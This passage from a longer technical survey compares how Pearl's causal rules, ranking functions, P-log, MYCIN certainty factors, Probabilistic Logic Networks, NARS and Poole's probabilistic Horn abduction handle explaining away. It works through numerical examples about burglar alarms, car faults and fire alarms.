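Someone who knows only that the sprinkler was on can infer wet grass as a causal belief and predict shiny grass and wet shoes from it, but the rule from wet grass to rain does not apply. Someone who notices that the grass is cold and shiny can infer wet grass as an evidential belief, and from it both predict wet shoes and infer rain. They can also infer that the sprinkler was on, because none of the three permitted steps makes either cause count against the other.

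This is a problem when someone knows that the sprinkler was on and also sees the shiny grass. Knowing about the sprinkler should make rain less credible, but the shiny grass makes "the grass is wet" an evidential belief, so the rule from wet grass to rain still applies. The three steps stop a predicted effect from suggesting other causes, but they don't withdraw a rival cause when there is evidence of the effect. Pearl acknowledged that the labels alone do not solve the problem of retraction.

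A system could avoid the forbidden step by having no causal rules. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, always reasoned from evidence to hypotheses. Pearl replied that people need predictions, even weak ones. Someone choosing between a book and a video game for Joe's birthday should consider whether Joe can read, even if the only clue is his father's job. Pearl also thought that causal rules could take the place of the missing exceptions.

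### Strong and weak causes

People know many exceptions to the rule that a car that won't start has a dead battery, but Pearl doubted that they store them with the rule. He suggested that a known cause of an effect could act as an "implicit censor", blocking every inference from that effect to another cause. The direction of causation determines which facts can do this. A driver might believe the car won't start because the starter is burned out or because his wife says it won't. The burned-out starter should block the inference to a dead battery because it causes the failure, while his wife's report should prompt that inference because it is an effect of the failure.

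To use censors, a program would have to record the reasons for each belief. If an effect had both a known cause and direct evidence, the program would not apply the evidential rules that lead to other causes. If it knew that the sprinkler was on, for example, it would not infer rain from shiny grass. If it had already inferred rain before learning about the sprinkler, it could use the recorded reasons to withdraw that conclusion.

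But treating every known cause as a censor brings back the problem with Joe. Suppose that his father is a professor and a test shows that he can read. His reading has both a known cause and direct evidence, so the program would not infer that he is over 7. Pearl's explanation is that a burned-out starter is a strong cause, whereas having a professor for a father is a weak one. Only strong causes should block rival explanations. For example, missing spark plugs are a strong cause because they always stop a car from starting, while old spark plugs are a weak cause because the car might still start.

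He conceded that a system needs degrees of support to make this distinction. To see how a probabilistic system makes it, suppose that a dead battery has a prior probability of 0.05 and always prevents the car from starting, and that other faults prevent it from starting on 1% of mornings.

| Spark plugs | Chance of failing to start with a good battery | Probability of a dead battery, given that the car fails to start |
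|---|---|---|
| new | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| old, causing failure on 2% of mornings | 0.030 | 0.64 |
| missing | 1 | 0.05 |

When a car won't start, learning that its spark plugs are old makes a dead battery less likely, though still the most likely explanation. Learning that the plugs are missing returns the probability of a dead battery to its prior, because the car would have failed to start whether or not the battery was dead. The causal arrow is the same in both cases, but the size of the reduction depends on how likely the plugs' condition alone is to stop the car from starting, which the labels c and e don't specify.

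Pearl recommended Bayesian analysis as a standard for designing better logical systems. In *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (1988), a revised version of the paper, he suggested that even a rough grading of rule strengths might provide most of the benefits.

### Using only causal rules

In *Evidential and Causal Reasoning*, Poole and Mackworth (2010) describe an alternative to writing rules in both directions. The modeller writes only causal rules, then uses abduction to reason from effects to causes and default assumptions to reason from causes to effects. In their version of the fire alarm example, fire and tampering are hypotheses that the program may assume to explain an observation. By default, it assumes that each cause has its usual effects.

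If Sam reports that people are leaving, there are two minimal explanations, one with a fire and one with tampering. If there is also smoke, only the explanation with a fire remains, because a fire accounts for both observations and tampering would add nothing. The program explains tampering away without a rule that mentions smoke as an exception.

Joe's case exposes the same weakness in minimality, which treats every cause that could account for the observation as a strong one. If one of the rules is that an English professor's child normally learns to read, the father's job is enough to explain a successful reading test, so the program doesn't need to assume that Joe is over 7.

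Later work brought default logic and causal reasoning closer together. Bochman translates Reiter's rules into a causal system in which every proposition that holds must have a cause, and shows that Pearl's later causal models fit the same form. Bochman also distinguishes defaults, which a reasoner must accept unless something refutes them, from other assumptions, which are optional. Diagnosis seems to need the optional kind. A driver can assume a dead battery to explain why the car won't start, but should not go on assuming it just because nobody has shown that the battery works.

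### Ranking possibilities by surprise

Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, offer an approach between rules without numbers and exact probabilities. In their example, the probability that a new book still in its wrapping is about astrology may be less than one in a million, but it rises to about 0.999 if removing the wrapping reveals a zodiac sign. A reasoner has to handle such changes, but seldom needs to know whether the initial probability was one in a million or one in two million.

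Their method replaces probabilities with ranks, whole numbers that measure surprise. A proposition with rank 0 would be no surprise, and higher ranks mean greater surprise. A rank of k stands for a probability of about εᵏ, where ε is a very small number. Strictly, the theory treats ε as infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any ordinary positive number. When ε is that small, only the largest term in a sum matters, so the laws of probability reduce to simple arithmetic on ranks, written κ:

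κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B))

κ(A | B) = κ(A and B) − κ(B)

A reasoner believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0. If A and "not A" both have rank 0, the reasoner is uncommitted.

Suppose that a dead battery has rank 1 and a burned-out starter has rank 2. Either fault normally stops the car from starting, so failure to start has rank 0 given either or both. If both parts are fine, failure to start has rank 3. The table lists the sum of the ranks for each combination. After an observation, we keep the rows that agree with it and subtract the lowest remaining total from each of their totals.

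| Battery | Starter | Total rank with the car not starting | Given that the car doesn't start | Given also that the starter has burned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead | fine | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 | excluded |
| fine | burned out | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dead | burned out | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 | 2 | 1 |
| fine | fine | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 | excluded |

When the car doesn't start, "the battery is fine" has rank 1, so the driver believes that the battery is dead. After the mechanic finds the burned-out starter, "the battery is fine" has rank 0 and "the battery is dead" has rank 1, so the driver again believes that the battery is fine. If ε were 0.01, the corresponding probability of a dead battery would be 0.99 after the failure and 0.01 after the discovery.

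Ranks can also represent a weak cause. If the driver knows only that the plugs are old, and this lowers the rank of an otherwise unexplained failure from 3 to 2, "the battery is fine" still has rank 1 after the car fails to start. The driver goes on believing that the battery is dead, as Pearl's treatment of weak causes requires. The belief also stays exactly as firm, although the corresponding probability would fall from 0.990 to 0.980, so ranks don't capture explaining away when the effect is this small.

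The ranks in the table add up as a Bayesian network's probabilities multiply, with one term for each variable given its parents. Goldszmidt and Pearl call such rankings stratified and show what can happen without this structure. Suppose the rules are that turning the key starts the car, but turning the key with a dead battery does not. If each combination gets the lowest rank the rules allow, a dead battery has rank 1 when someone turns the key and rank 0 when nobody does. Turning the key would then be a reason to believe the battery is fine, before anyone knows whether the car has started. In a stratified ranking, a dead battery has rank 1 in both cases.

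When belief is defined by ranks, a reasoner who believes A and believes B also believes both together. A probability threshold does not guarantee this. With a threshold of 0.5, two independent propositions could each pass at 0.7 while their conjunction failed at 0.49. However, small chances do not accumulate under ranks. If a machine has 100 parts and each part's failure has rank 1, the failure of at least one part also has rank 1, so the reasoner believes that every part works. If each part fails independently with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one has failed is 0.63.

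In a ranked model, belief does not weaken along a chain of uncertain steps. Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, consider a chain in which each variable is true with probability 0.8 if the previous one is true and 0.2 if the previous one is false. If the first variable is true, the probabilities of the next three are 0.8, 0.68 and 0.61, and later ones approach 0.5. With ε set at 0.2, the ranked version of this chain assigns the same strength of belief to every variable.

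Two experiments from the 1990s suggest that these losses are often tolerable in diagnosis. Darwiche and Goldszmidt compared ranks with probabilities on a network for a car that won't start, using eight sets of observations. With ε at 0.2, both methods put the faults in the same order, apart from ties in the ranks. With ε at 0.02, the two most likely faults swapped places in three of the eight cases, because the coarser scale had erased some differences in the tables.

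*An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion, Provan and colleagues, 2013) tested 116 cases on a similar network and measured the average probability that each method gave to the true fault. Ranks did as well as probabilities until the average prior of a fault reached about 0.03, and much worse at priors of 0.09 and above. Ranks are therefore most useful for machines with rare faults. When causes are common, such as old spark plugs or winter colds, the size of the discount matters and a diagnostician needs real probabilities.

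### A robot and an event of probability zero

Ranks keep rare events possible, but ordinary conditioning can't raise a probability of 0. If P(A) is 0, then P(A and B) is also 0, so P(A | B) is 0 for any evidence B with probability above 0. Gelfond and Rushton, in *Nonmonotonicity of Probabilistic Reasoning*, conclude that conditioning is only partly nonmonotonic because it can change the probability of A only by discarding possible worlds, the complete situations to which a model gives probabilities. They argue that a truly nonmonotonic reasoner must also be able to create new possible worlds.

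Their example uses P-log, a language that adds probabilities to Answer Set Prolog. An Answer Set Prolog program describes the sets of beliefs that a rational reasoner could hold, and P-log treats each set as a possible world. According to *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (Baral, Gelfond and Rushton, 2008), the reasoner should believe only what the program forces it to believe. `not faulty` means that there is no reason to believe `faulty`, which is weaker than knowing that `faulty` is false.

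A robot in room r0 tries to move to room r1. Leaving out the declarations, the program is:

```
in(0) = r0
move = r1
in(1) = r1 ← move = r1, not faulty
random(in(1)) ← faulty, move = r1
pr(in(1) = r1 | faulty, move = r1) = 0.8
```

The third line means that the robot ends up in r1 unless there is reason to think it is faulty. The last two lines make the outcome random for a faulty robot, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is.

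Nothing in the program supports `faulty`, so `not faulty` holds and the third line puts the robot in r1. This is the only possible world, so the probability that the robot stays in r0 is 0. If we add the fact `faulty`, the fourth line applies instead of the third, and there are two possible worlds. The robot reaches r1 in one, with probability 0.8, and stays in r0 in the other, with probability 0.2. Conditioning could not produce this change, because it cannot raise a probability from 0.

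P-log can also condition in the ordinary way, and Baral and colleagues prove that adding an observation gives the usual conditional probability. Adding the same statement as a fact can give a different result. One of their examples can be read as a model of rain and wet grass. Rain has probability 0.5, and the grass is wet if it rains and dry by default otherwise. Observing wet grass rules out the world without rain, so rain becomes certain. Adding wet grass as a fact makes the grass wet with or without rain, so the probability of rain remains 0.5. Only the observation supports abduction, much as only an evidential belief does in Pearl's system.

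A Bayesian would reply that the robot model should have given a fault some probability from the start. If the prior probability of a fault is 0.01, the probability that the robot stays in r0 is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. Learning of the fault raises this to 0.2 by ordinary conditioning, without adding new possible worlds.

This richer model can also diagnose a fault, whereas the P-log program can only respond when told of one. If someone sees that the robot is still in r0, the Bayesian can infer a fault with certainty, because only a faulty robot fails to move. In the P-log program, the same observation eliminates the only possible world, so the probability of a fault is undefined. P-log's users could fix this by making `faulty` random with probability 0.01, as the Bayesian advises.

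The advice is harder to follow when nobody has thought of the fault. Leaks, like those in Henrion and colleagues' car network, let a driver conclude that something unlisted has gone wrong. But a leak doesn't specify how a newly discovered fault behaves, so the modeller must add a variable and fill in its probability table. Conditioning cannot do that, and Gelfond and Rushton rightly make the same point about learning a new default rule or a new term.

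However, their move from 0 to 0.2 illustrates it poorly, because the program already contains the word `faulty` and the figure 0.8 before anyone learns that the robot is faulty. The modeller had foreseen the fault but chose not to give it a prior. The model itself changes one step earlier, when Gelfond and Rushton add the two lines about how a faulty robot behaves.

They also point out that the remark "the robot might be faulty" is informative even though it rules nothing out. In their account, it introduces a possibility the listener had not considered. If the listener had already considered it, a Bayesian can treat the remark as evidence of a fault, because people are more likely to say such a thing when they have seen signs of trouble.

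P-log's practical advantage is that modellers don't have to estimate a prior for every exception. Baral and colleagues accept that other formal languages could handle their examples with enough effort. But they claim that P-log programs stay close to an ordinary description of the problem, and that new knowledge can be added as extra lines without changing old ones. This is useful in a large system such as the space shuttle's manoeuvring jets, where the team reports using P-log to diagnose faults among 66 valves and 33 switches.

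Explaining away works with possibilities already in the model. A driver who blames the battery when a car won't start can withdraw that conclusion by conditioning on new evidence, provided the model already includes a burned-out starter with a prior above 0. If the real cause is an immobiliser the driver has never heard of, someone has to add it to the model before it can be considered as an alternative to the battery.

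## Systems that update belief one rule at a time

Someone who learns about immobilisers can add a rule about them without rewriting the rules about batteries. This made rules attractive to builders of large expert systems, many of whom handled uncertainty by attaching a number to each rule and combining the numbers as the program ran. Such systems tend to miss explaining away. How strongly an alarm suggests a burglary depends on whether there has also been an earthquake, and a rule that mentions only alarms and burglaries can't take the earthquake into account.

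### Certainty factors in MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed certainty factors in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, which diagnosed meningitis and blood infections. A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 attached to a rule of the form "if e then h". It measures how much the evidence e raises or lowers belief in the hypothesis h, so a factor of 0.5 doesn't mean that h has a probability of 0.5.

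In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman illustrates the method with a story about a burglar alarm. Dr Watson, who is fond of practical jokes, phones his neighbour Mr Holmes to say that Holmes's alarm is sounding. Holmes then calls Mrs Gibbons, who sometimes drinks but is far more reliable, and she confirms that it is.

| Rule | Certainty factor |
|---|---|
| if Watson reports the alarm, then the alarm is sounding | 0.5 |
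| if Gibbons reports the alarm, then the alarm is sounding | 0.9 |
| if the alarm is sounding, then there is a burglary | 0.99 |

Two positive factors x and y for the same hypothesis combine as x + y − xy, so the two calls together support the alarm with a factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45, or 0.95. Positive factors multiply along a chain of rules, so the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

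Heckerman found a probabilistic interpretation of the first formula. If evidence has a likelihood ratio λ of at least 1, its certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ; if λ is below 1, the factor is λ − 1. Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2, Gibbons's 0.9 to 10, and the combined 0.95 to 20. The formula multiplies the likelihood ratios, as Bayes' rule does when the two reports are independent both given the alarm and given no alarm.

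The chain formula only approximates probability theory. To multiply the factors of "if a then b" and "if b then c", a system must also assume that a and c are independent once it is known whether b is true.

### The burglar alarm and the earthquake

Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), use an earlier version of the story. Holmes is about to rush home after his neighbour's call when he remembers that an earthquake set off the alarm last time. On the drive he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away. The alarm strongly supports a burglary until he hears the report, then supports it much less because the earthquake explains the alarm away. The rule "if alarm then burglary" needs one certainty factor before the report and another afterwards, but a rule can have only one.

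In the fire alarm network, the rule "if alarm then fire" would need a factor of 0.98 before the tampering is known and −0.41 afterwards, because knowing about the tampering lowers the alarm's likelihood ratio for fire from 57 to 0.59.

A system with a single factor can even move belief in the wrong direction. Heckerman extends the Holmes example with the rules "if newscast then earthquake" (factor 0.9998) and "if earthquake then alarm" (factor 0.95). Multiplying the factors along the chain from the newscast to the burglary gives 0.94, so news of an earthquake supports a burglary as strongly as the two neighbours' calls together. When the calls and the newscast are combined, the factor is 0.9975 for the alarm and 0.988 for a burglary. The likelihood ratio for a burglary rises from 17 to 80, although the newscast should have lowered it.

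This chain predicts an alarm from an earthquake and then uses the prediction as evidence of a burglary. Pearl's labels for causal and evidential rules would block it, but certainty factors don't record which kind a rule is.

A modeller might add the rule "if earthquake then burglary", with a factor of −0.7. But this rule would lower belief in a burglary even if no neighbour had phoned, when an earthquake would be no reason to doubt that one had happened. The corresponding rule for the fire alarm, "if tampering then fire", would need a factor of 0 before the alarm sounds and −0.99 afterwards.

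Heckerman and Horvitz found that rules can represent the story correctly only if each rule covers a whole combination of observations:

| Neighbour phones | Radio reports an earthquake | Factor for burglary |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.8 |
| no | yes | −0.01 |
| no | no | −0.05 |

This works for two observations. Suppose instead that the radio report is garbled and Holmes has to infer the earthquake from ten small clues. With the phone call, that makes eleven true-or-false observations, so the system needs 2¹¹, or 2,048, rules about burglary, one for each combination. In a Bayesian network, each clue that depends only on the earthquake adds two numbers, or twenty for all ten. The rules also obscure the reason for the pattern, which is that earthquakes set off alarms.

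Bayesian networks have a similar problem, but it is confined to the causes of a single effect. An alarm with ten true-or-false causes needs a table of 1,024 entries, unless the modeller can use a noisy-OR, which needs only eleven numbers.

### Why logical rules can stand alone

A rule about parallel lines doesn't have this problem. If two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, no matter how someone learned that they are parallel (detachment) or what else that person knows (locality). Heckerman, following Pearl, uses these terms for the two properties. The chain from the newscast to the burglary violates detachment, because belief in the alarm should support a burglary when it comes from the neighbours but not when it comes from the earthquake. The rule with a factor of −0.7 violates locality, because it holds only if there is evidence of an alarm.

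Uncertain rules lack these properties because they summarise exceptions without listing them. Burglaries don't always set off alarms, and alarms sometimes sound without a burglary. The modeller has compressed the reasons for this into one number. When a second rule concerns one of those reasons, such as an earthquake, the original number no longer applies.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a paper from the 1980s, separates two claims made about rules. Syntactic modularity means that a modeller can write and edit each rule separately. Semantic modularity means that a rule's meaning doesn't depend on the rest of the system. Logical rules have both properties, but uncertain rules usually have only the first. Adding an uncertain rule can therefore be deceptively easy, because it may make the numbers on existing rules wrong. *Modular Belief Updates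 and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) identifies the same assumption of modularity in INTERNIST-1, another influential medical expert system.

The problem also arises without competing causes. In one of Heckerman and Horvitz's examples, someone holds one of three jars, chosen at random. Jar 1 contains one white and one black jelly bean, jar 2 contains two white ones and jar 3 two black ones. The person draws one bean at a time and puts it back. If the first bean is black, the probability of jar 1 stays at 1/3, because jar 2 is ruled out and jar 3 becomes twice as likely. If a black bean follows a white one, the jar must be jar 1. So the rule "if black then jar 1" needs a factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

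The draws are independent given any particular jar, but not given only that the jar isn't jar 1. In that case, a white bean means the jar is jar 2, so the next bean must also be white. The formula x + y − xy needs both kinds of independence. Shortliffe and Buchanan meant their method to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of earlier Bayesian programs, but those programs assumed independence only given each hypothesis, which is easier to satisfy.

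A system that uses certainty factors can also count the same evidence several times. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl disaster killed thousands of people all come from a single phone interview. If each report had a factor of 0.8, the three together would have a factor of 0.992, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 5 for one report to 125 for three. Three reports known to share a source should count for little more than one.

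### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is a later attempt to combine local rules with probability theory. Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues designed it as the reasoning component of a general-purpose AI system (*Probabilistic Logic Networks*, 2008). It had to handle billions of premises or more from many sources and support several kinds of inference in the same framework.

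In the simplest form, each statement has a strength, which is usually a probability, and a confidence from 0 to 1, which measures how much evidence supports the strength. One formula for confidence is N/(N + k), where N is the amount of evidence and k is an adjustable constant. If k is 10, thirty observations give a confidence of 0.75 and ninety give 0.9. A strength of 0.6 with a confidence of 0 carries no information. Confidence distinguishes a coin that someone has tossed a thousand times from one that nobody has tossed, even when both have a strength of 0.5.

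PLN's basic statements relate sets. The strength of "gulls are birds" is the proportion of gulls that are birds, P(bird | gull). In the fire alarm example, the sets are the nights with a fire, the nights with tampering and the nights when the alarm sounds.

The deduction rule goes from "A's are B's" and "B's are C's" to "A's are C's", as in inferring that gulls fly because gulls are birds and birds fly. Its formula is

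P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A)

The first product covers the A's that are B's, and the second covers the rest. PLN calculates P(C | not B) as [P(C) − P(C | B) × P(B)] / P(not B). An exact formula would use P(C | A, B) and P(C | A, not B), but PLN replaces them with P(C | B) and P(C | not B). It therefore assumes that A and C are independent given B and given not B, which is the assumption behind multiplying certainty factors along a chain.

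PLN's inversion rule is Bayes' rule, which turns P(B | C) into P(C | B). The book states this rule with the two priors swapped, but its later formulas use them correctly.

PLN's abduction rule starts with "A's are B's" and "C's are B's" and estimates how many A's are C's. Whales suckle their young and mammals suckle their young, so perhaps whales are mammals. To derive the formula, we replace P(C | B) in the deduction formula with its value by inversion, P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B). P(C | not B) then becomes P(C) × [1 − P(B | C)] / [1 − P(B)]. The result is

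P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B) + [1 − P(B | A)] × [1 − P(B | C)] × P(C) / [1 − P(B)]

Inversion is exact, so abduction depends on the same independence assumption as deduction.

The name "abduction" can be confusing, because this rule doesn't infer a cause from an observation. PLN infers a fire from an alarm by inversion, which correctly gives 0.9802 × 0.01/0.02673, or 0.367. Goertzel and colleagues say that abduction in the scientific sense would also need a process for generating hypotheses and many other PLN rules to test them.

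A fourth rule, revision, merges separate estimates of the same statement. It accounts for the amount of evidence behind each estimate and relies on its own heuristic assumptions about independence.

### Inferring a fire from tampering

Nights with tampering tend to be nights with an alarm, and so do nights with a fire. The abduction rule can therefore estimate the probability of a fire given tampering. The fire alarm network supplies the five numbers it needs:

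- P(fire) = 0.01
- P(tampering) = 0.02, which the formula uses only indirectly
- P(alarm) = 0.02673
- P(alarm | tampering) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.8465
- P(alarm | fire) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9802

The first product is 0.8465 × 0.9802 × 0.01/0.02673, or 0.3104. The second is 0.1535 × 0.0198 × 0.01/0.9733, or 0.00003. PLN thus gives a fire a probability of about 0.31 if someone has tampered with the alarm. In the network, the probability is 0.01, the same as the prior, and it falls to 0.006 if the alarm has also sounded.

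The error comes from the independence assumption. When the alarm sounds, a fire has a probability of 0.367, but if there has also been tampering, it has a probability of only 0.0059. PLN uses the first figure where it needs the second. When the alarm is silent, it uses 0.0002 instead of 0.033. With the correct figures, the calculation is

0.8465 × 0.0059 + 0.1535 × 0.033 = 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01

Learning that someone tampered with the alarm makes a fire less likely if the alarm has sounded and more likely if it hasn't. These two effects cancel out when nobody knows whether it has sounded.

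Rearranging the abduction formula shows that the direction of the error doesn't depend on these particular numbers:

P(C | A) = P(C) × {1 + [P(B | A) − P(B)] × [P(B | C) − P(B)] / (P(B) × [1 − P(B)])}

If A and C each make B more likely, both differences are positive, so the rule always treats A as evidence for C. This makes sense for whales and mammals, since sharing an unusual property is a reason to think two categories overlap. The same inference is wrong for two independent causes, because learning about one should not change the probability of the other until someone observes the effect.

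The same assumption is harmless in the other two patterns that three variables can form:

| Pattern | Question | PLN | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| chain | Are people leaving, given tampering? | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| common cause | Is there smoke, given an alarm? | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| common effect | Is there a fire, given tampering? | 0.310 | 0.010 |

In the chain and the common cause, the outer variables are independent given the middle one, as PLN assumes. The abduction formula also gives 0.336 for smoke if its premises are P(fire | alarm) and P(fire | smoke), so the error does not come from the form of the rule. But a strength is only a conditional probability, which is not enough to determine whether the middle term is a common cause or a common effect.

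### How PLN can allow for dependence

Goertzel and colleagues defend the independence assumption by supposing that only the sizes of three sets and two of their overlaps are known. They treat every arrangement with those sizes as equally likely, and prove that the average strength equals the result of the deduction formula. For the fire alarm, the available numbers are compatible with any probability of a fire given tampering from about 0.0001 to 0.5. An estimate of 0.31 is defensible for someone who knows nothing else, but a technician who knows that fires and tampering are unrelated can just use the prior probability of a fire.

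The book discounts confidence by estimating how far errors in the premises could affect the conclusion. Here the premises are exact, so the confidence may not show a user that the strength is unreliable.

The book acknowledges that an unknown dependence makes the results inaccurate, which it calls "an unavoidable problem". If the system knows about a dependence, it can use that knowledge in place of the assumption. The exact calculation is

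P(C | A) = [P(A, B, C) + P(A, not B, C)] / P(A)

Tampering and a fire occur together with an alarm on 0.01% of nights, and without an alarm on another 0.01%. Dividing the total by the 2% of nights with tampering gives the correct value, 0.01. The book's formula also divides the two terms by P(B) and 1 − P(B), apparently by mistake, and would give 0.19.

PLN can also represent explaining away directly, because its statements can have joint premises and can apply within a context. A context restricts a statement to some of the cases, such as the nights with tampering. On those nights, the probability of a fire is 0.01, the probability that the alarm sounds is 0.8465, and the probability that it sounds if there is a fire is 0.5. Inversion within this context gives the probability of a fire when the alarm sounds as 0.5 × 0.01/0.8465, or 0.0059, which matches the network. To get this result, the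 system needs to have those three strengths and use them. If it took the probability of a fire on nights with tampering from the abduction rule instead, the same inversion would give 0.18.

Limiting the context to nights with an alarm would not be enough by itself. In that context, every night with a fire or tampering also has an alarm, so the abduction rule's first product reduces to the probability of a fire, 0.367, and the second covers no cases. Learning of the tampering would therefore leave the probability of a fire unchanged.

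Two of the book's other refinements don't help here. One adjusts the assumed size of the universe, meaning the total number of cases, to make the second product in the deduction formula more accurate. In a test on newspaper articles, this method used a few hundred triples of words to estimate the number of sentences to within 20,000 of the true figure of about 650,000. But the second product contributes only 0.00003 to the fire estimate, so correcting it could not remove the error.

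The other refinement concerns cohesive sets, whose members resemble one another more than random pairs do. If two such sets are known to overlap, they usually overlap more than independence would predict, so Goertzel and colleagues recommend a higher strength. This is sensible for birds and animals that fly, but for fire and tampering it would raise an estimate of 0.31 that is already too high.

Goertzel and colleagues describe basic PLN as "not all that tremendously different" from a loopy Bayesian network, in which variables repeatedly exchange messages around a graph that may contain cycles. An important difference for explaining away is that PLN's abduction rule uses only the alarm's probability given each cause separately. In a Bayesian network, messages between fire and tampering pass through the alarm's full table, which gives its probability for each combination of causes.

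PLN gives this up to gain flexibility. Its premises can come from different bodies of evidence, so the gulls that someone identified as birds need not be among the birds that someone saw flying. A system can introduce new terms while reasoning, and can also reason about properties, time and general statements with variables. Goertzel and colleagues used PLN to combine statements from different biomedical abstracts into conclusions that none of the abstracts contained, and to teach a simulated character to play fetch. Nobody could easily draw up a complete Bayesian network in advance for such open-ended tasks. But a system that searches for connections between terms will find many pairs of causes with a common effect, and the abduction rule will treat each pair as mutually supporting unless something prevents it.

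### NARS and current work on Hyperon

PLN grew out of the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which Pei Wang developed for reasoning with limited evidence. The two systems' deduction, induction and abduction rules have the same form, but their numbers have different meanings because Wang deliberately avoided a probabilistic interpretation and gave each rule its own formula instead of deriving abduction from Bayes' rule. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (2024) reports that the product of strength and confidence is nevertheless often similar in the two systems when little is known about the probabilities of the individual terms.

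NARS can revise a conclusion when it receives more evidence. According to Temple University's *NARS as an AGI*, revision takes a weighted average of the frequencies in two separate bodies of evidence and gives the result a higher confidence than either had alone. Suppose a system treats the estimate of 0.31 as worth ten observations, then receives records of 100 nights with tampering, one of which had a fire. The weighted average is (10 × 0.31 + 100 × 0.01)/110, or 0.037, so the new evidence reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Revision also doesn't lower the probability of a fire because tampering accounts for the alarm, since it combines evidence about one statement and doesn't compare two causes.

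Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* explains that when several estimates answer the same question, NARS prefers the one with the highest confidence, and when it has to select an item, it prefers the one with the highest expected value. A diagnostic program could use the second rule to choose tampering over fire as the likelier cause of an alarm, but that choice would not in itself reduce the program's belief in a fire.

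Work on PLN now continues within Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes Hyperon as a mostly new version of the OpenCog framework for artificial general intelligence. OpenCog no longer maintains its older PLN software. The newer version, from TrueAGI, one of the organisations developing Hyperon, still has explicit formulas for deduction, induction and abduction, along with methods for combining evidence and limiting the number of inferences. It answers a query with a truth value and an evidential base, which records the evidence behind the answer.

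Such a record could solve the Chernobyl problem, because the system could detect that three news reports rest on the same interview. It does not solve the problem of the two causes, because the evidence that tampering sets off alarms can be entirely separate from the evidence that fires do. In that case, a check for shared evidence would not detect the problem.

Other work on Hyperon could address the problem more directly. TrueAGI's *Experimental PLN for Hyperon* includes a manuscript on nuPLN, which is meant to give PLN complete mathematical foundations based on one global probability distribution. A single distribution would stop the system from giving incompatible answers about fire, tampering and the alarm, although someone would still have to specify which are independent. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, a third-party summary, also mentions a version of PLN that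 uses factor graphs. A factor graph can connect several variables to a single table, so it could hold the alarm's probability for every combination of fire and tampering. A version of PLN that used such a table could explain away either cause, whereas one that relied on the 2008 abduction formula would still infer a fire from tampering.

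## Logic programs and Markov logic with probabilities

A factor graph represents competition between causes by storing a number for every combination of them, but logic programs can do this with ordinary rules. The rules are certain, the assumptions behind them have probabilities, and together they define a single distribution over everything the program describes. If either tampering or fire can set off an alarm, then once the program is conditioned on the alarm, learning of tampering lowers the probability of fire, without a rule relating the two.

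*Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026) credits Poole with introducing this kind of abduction in 1993, under the name probabilistic Horn abduction.

### Certain rules and uncertain assumptions

A program in Poole's language consists of definite clauses, which hold without exception, and declarations such as

```
disjoint([tampering(yes): 0.02, tampering(no): 0.98])
```

Each declaration lists assumptions of which exactly one is true, with their priors. Assumptions from different declarations are independent until someone observes something.

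To find the probability of an observation, the program finds all the observation's minimal explanations, multiplies the priors of the assumptions in each, and adds the products. The posterior of a hypothesis is this sum for the observation and the hypothesis together, divided by the sum for the observation alone.

Adding the products is correct only if exactly one explanation holds whenever the observation does. The rules for each atom must therefore be covering, which means the atom is true only if the body of one of its rules is true. Otherwise the sum leaves out some of the ways the observation could have come about. A modeller who can't list every cause of an alarm can add the rule `alarm ← some_other_reason` and give the new assumption a prior, which works like a leak.

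The bodies of the rules for an atom must also be mutually exclusive, or the sum will count some cases twice. The rules `wet ← rain` and `wet ← sprinkler` break this condition because both bodies can be true on the same day. The modeller can fix this by changing the second rule to `wet ← sprinkler ∧ no_rain`.

In addition, no rule may have an assumption as its head, since an assumption that follows from others can't be independent of them. The rules must also be free of cycles, so that a backward search from an observation always ends. Poole leaves the user to ensure that the rules are covering and exclusive, because the program cannot check facts about the world.

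Making the rules exclusive can change which explanation is most likely. Suppose that a burglary has a prior of 0.15 and an earthquake 0.16, and that either always sets off an alarm. If the burglary rule comes first, the two explanations are "burglary" (0.15) and "earthquake and no burglary" (0.136). If the earthquake rule comes first, they are "earthquake" (0.16) and "burglary and no earthquake" (0.126). The most likely explanation depends on the order of the rules, although the probabilities add up to 0.286 either way. Poole avoids this problem by using explanations only to calculate probabilities and attaching no importance to the most likely one.

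Causes that don't always produce their effects need more care. Poole's recipe for diseases allows a second disease to cause a symptom only if the patient doesn't have the first. If we ignore the leak and apply this recipe to the wet robot, a robot carrying coffee in the rain would be wet with probability 0.3, because the recipe doesn't let spilled coffee wet the robot when it's raining. The correct probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. To get it, the second rule should exclude only the cases in which the first cause produced the effect.

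### Three inverters

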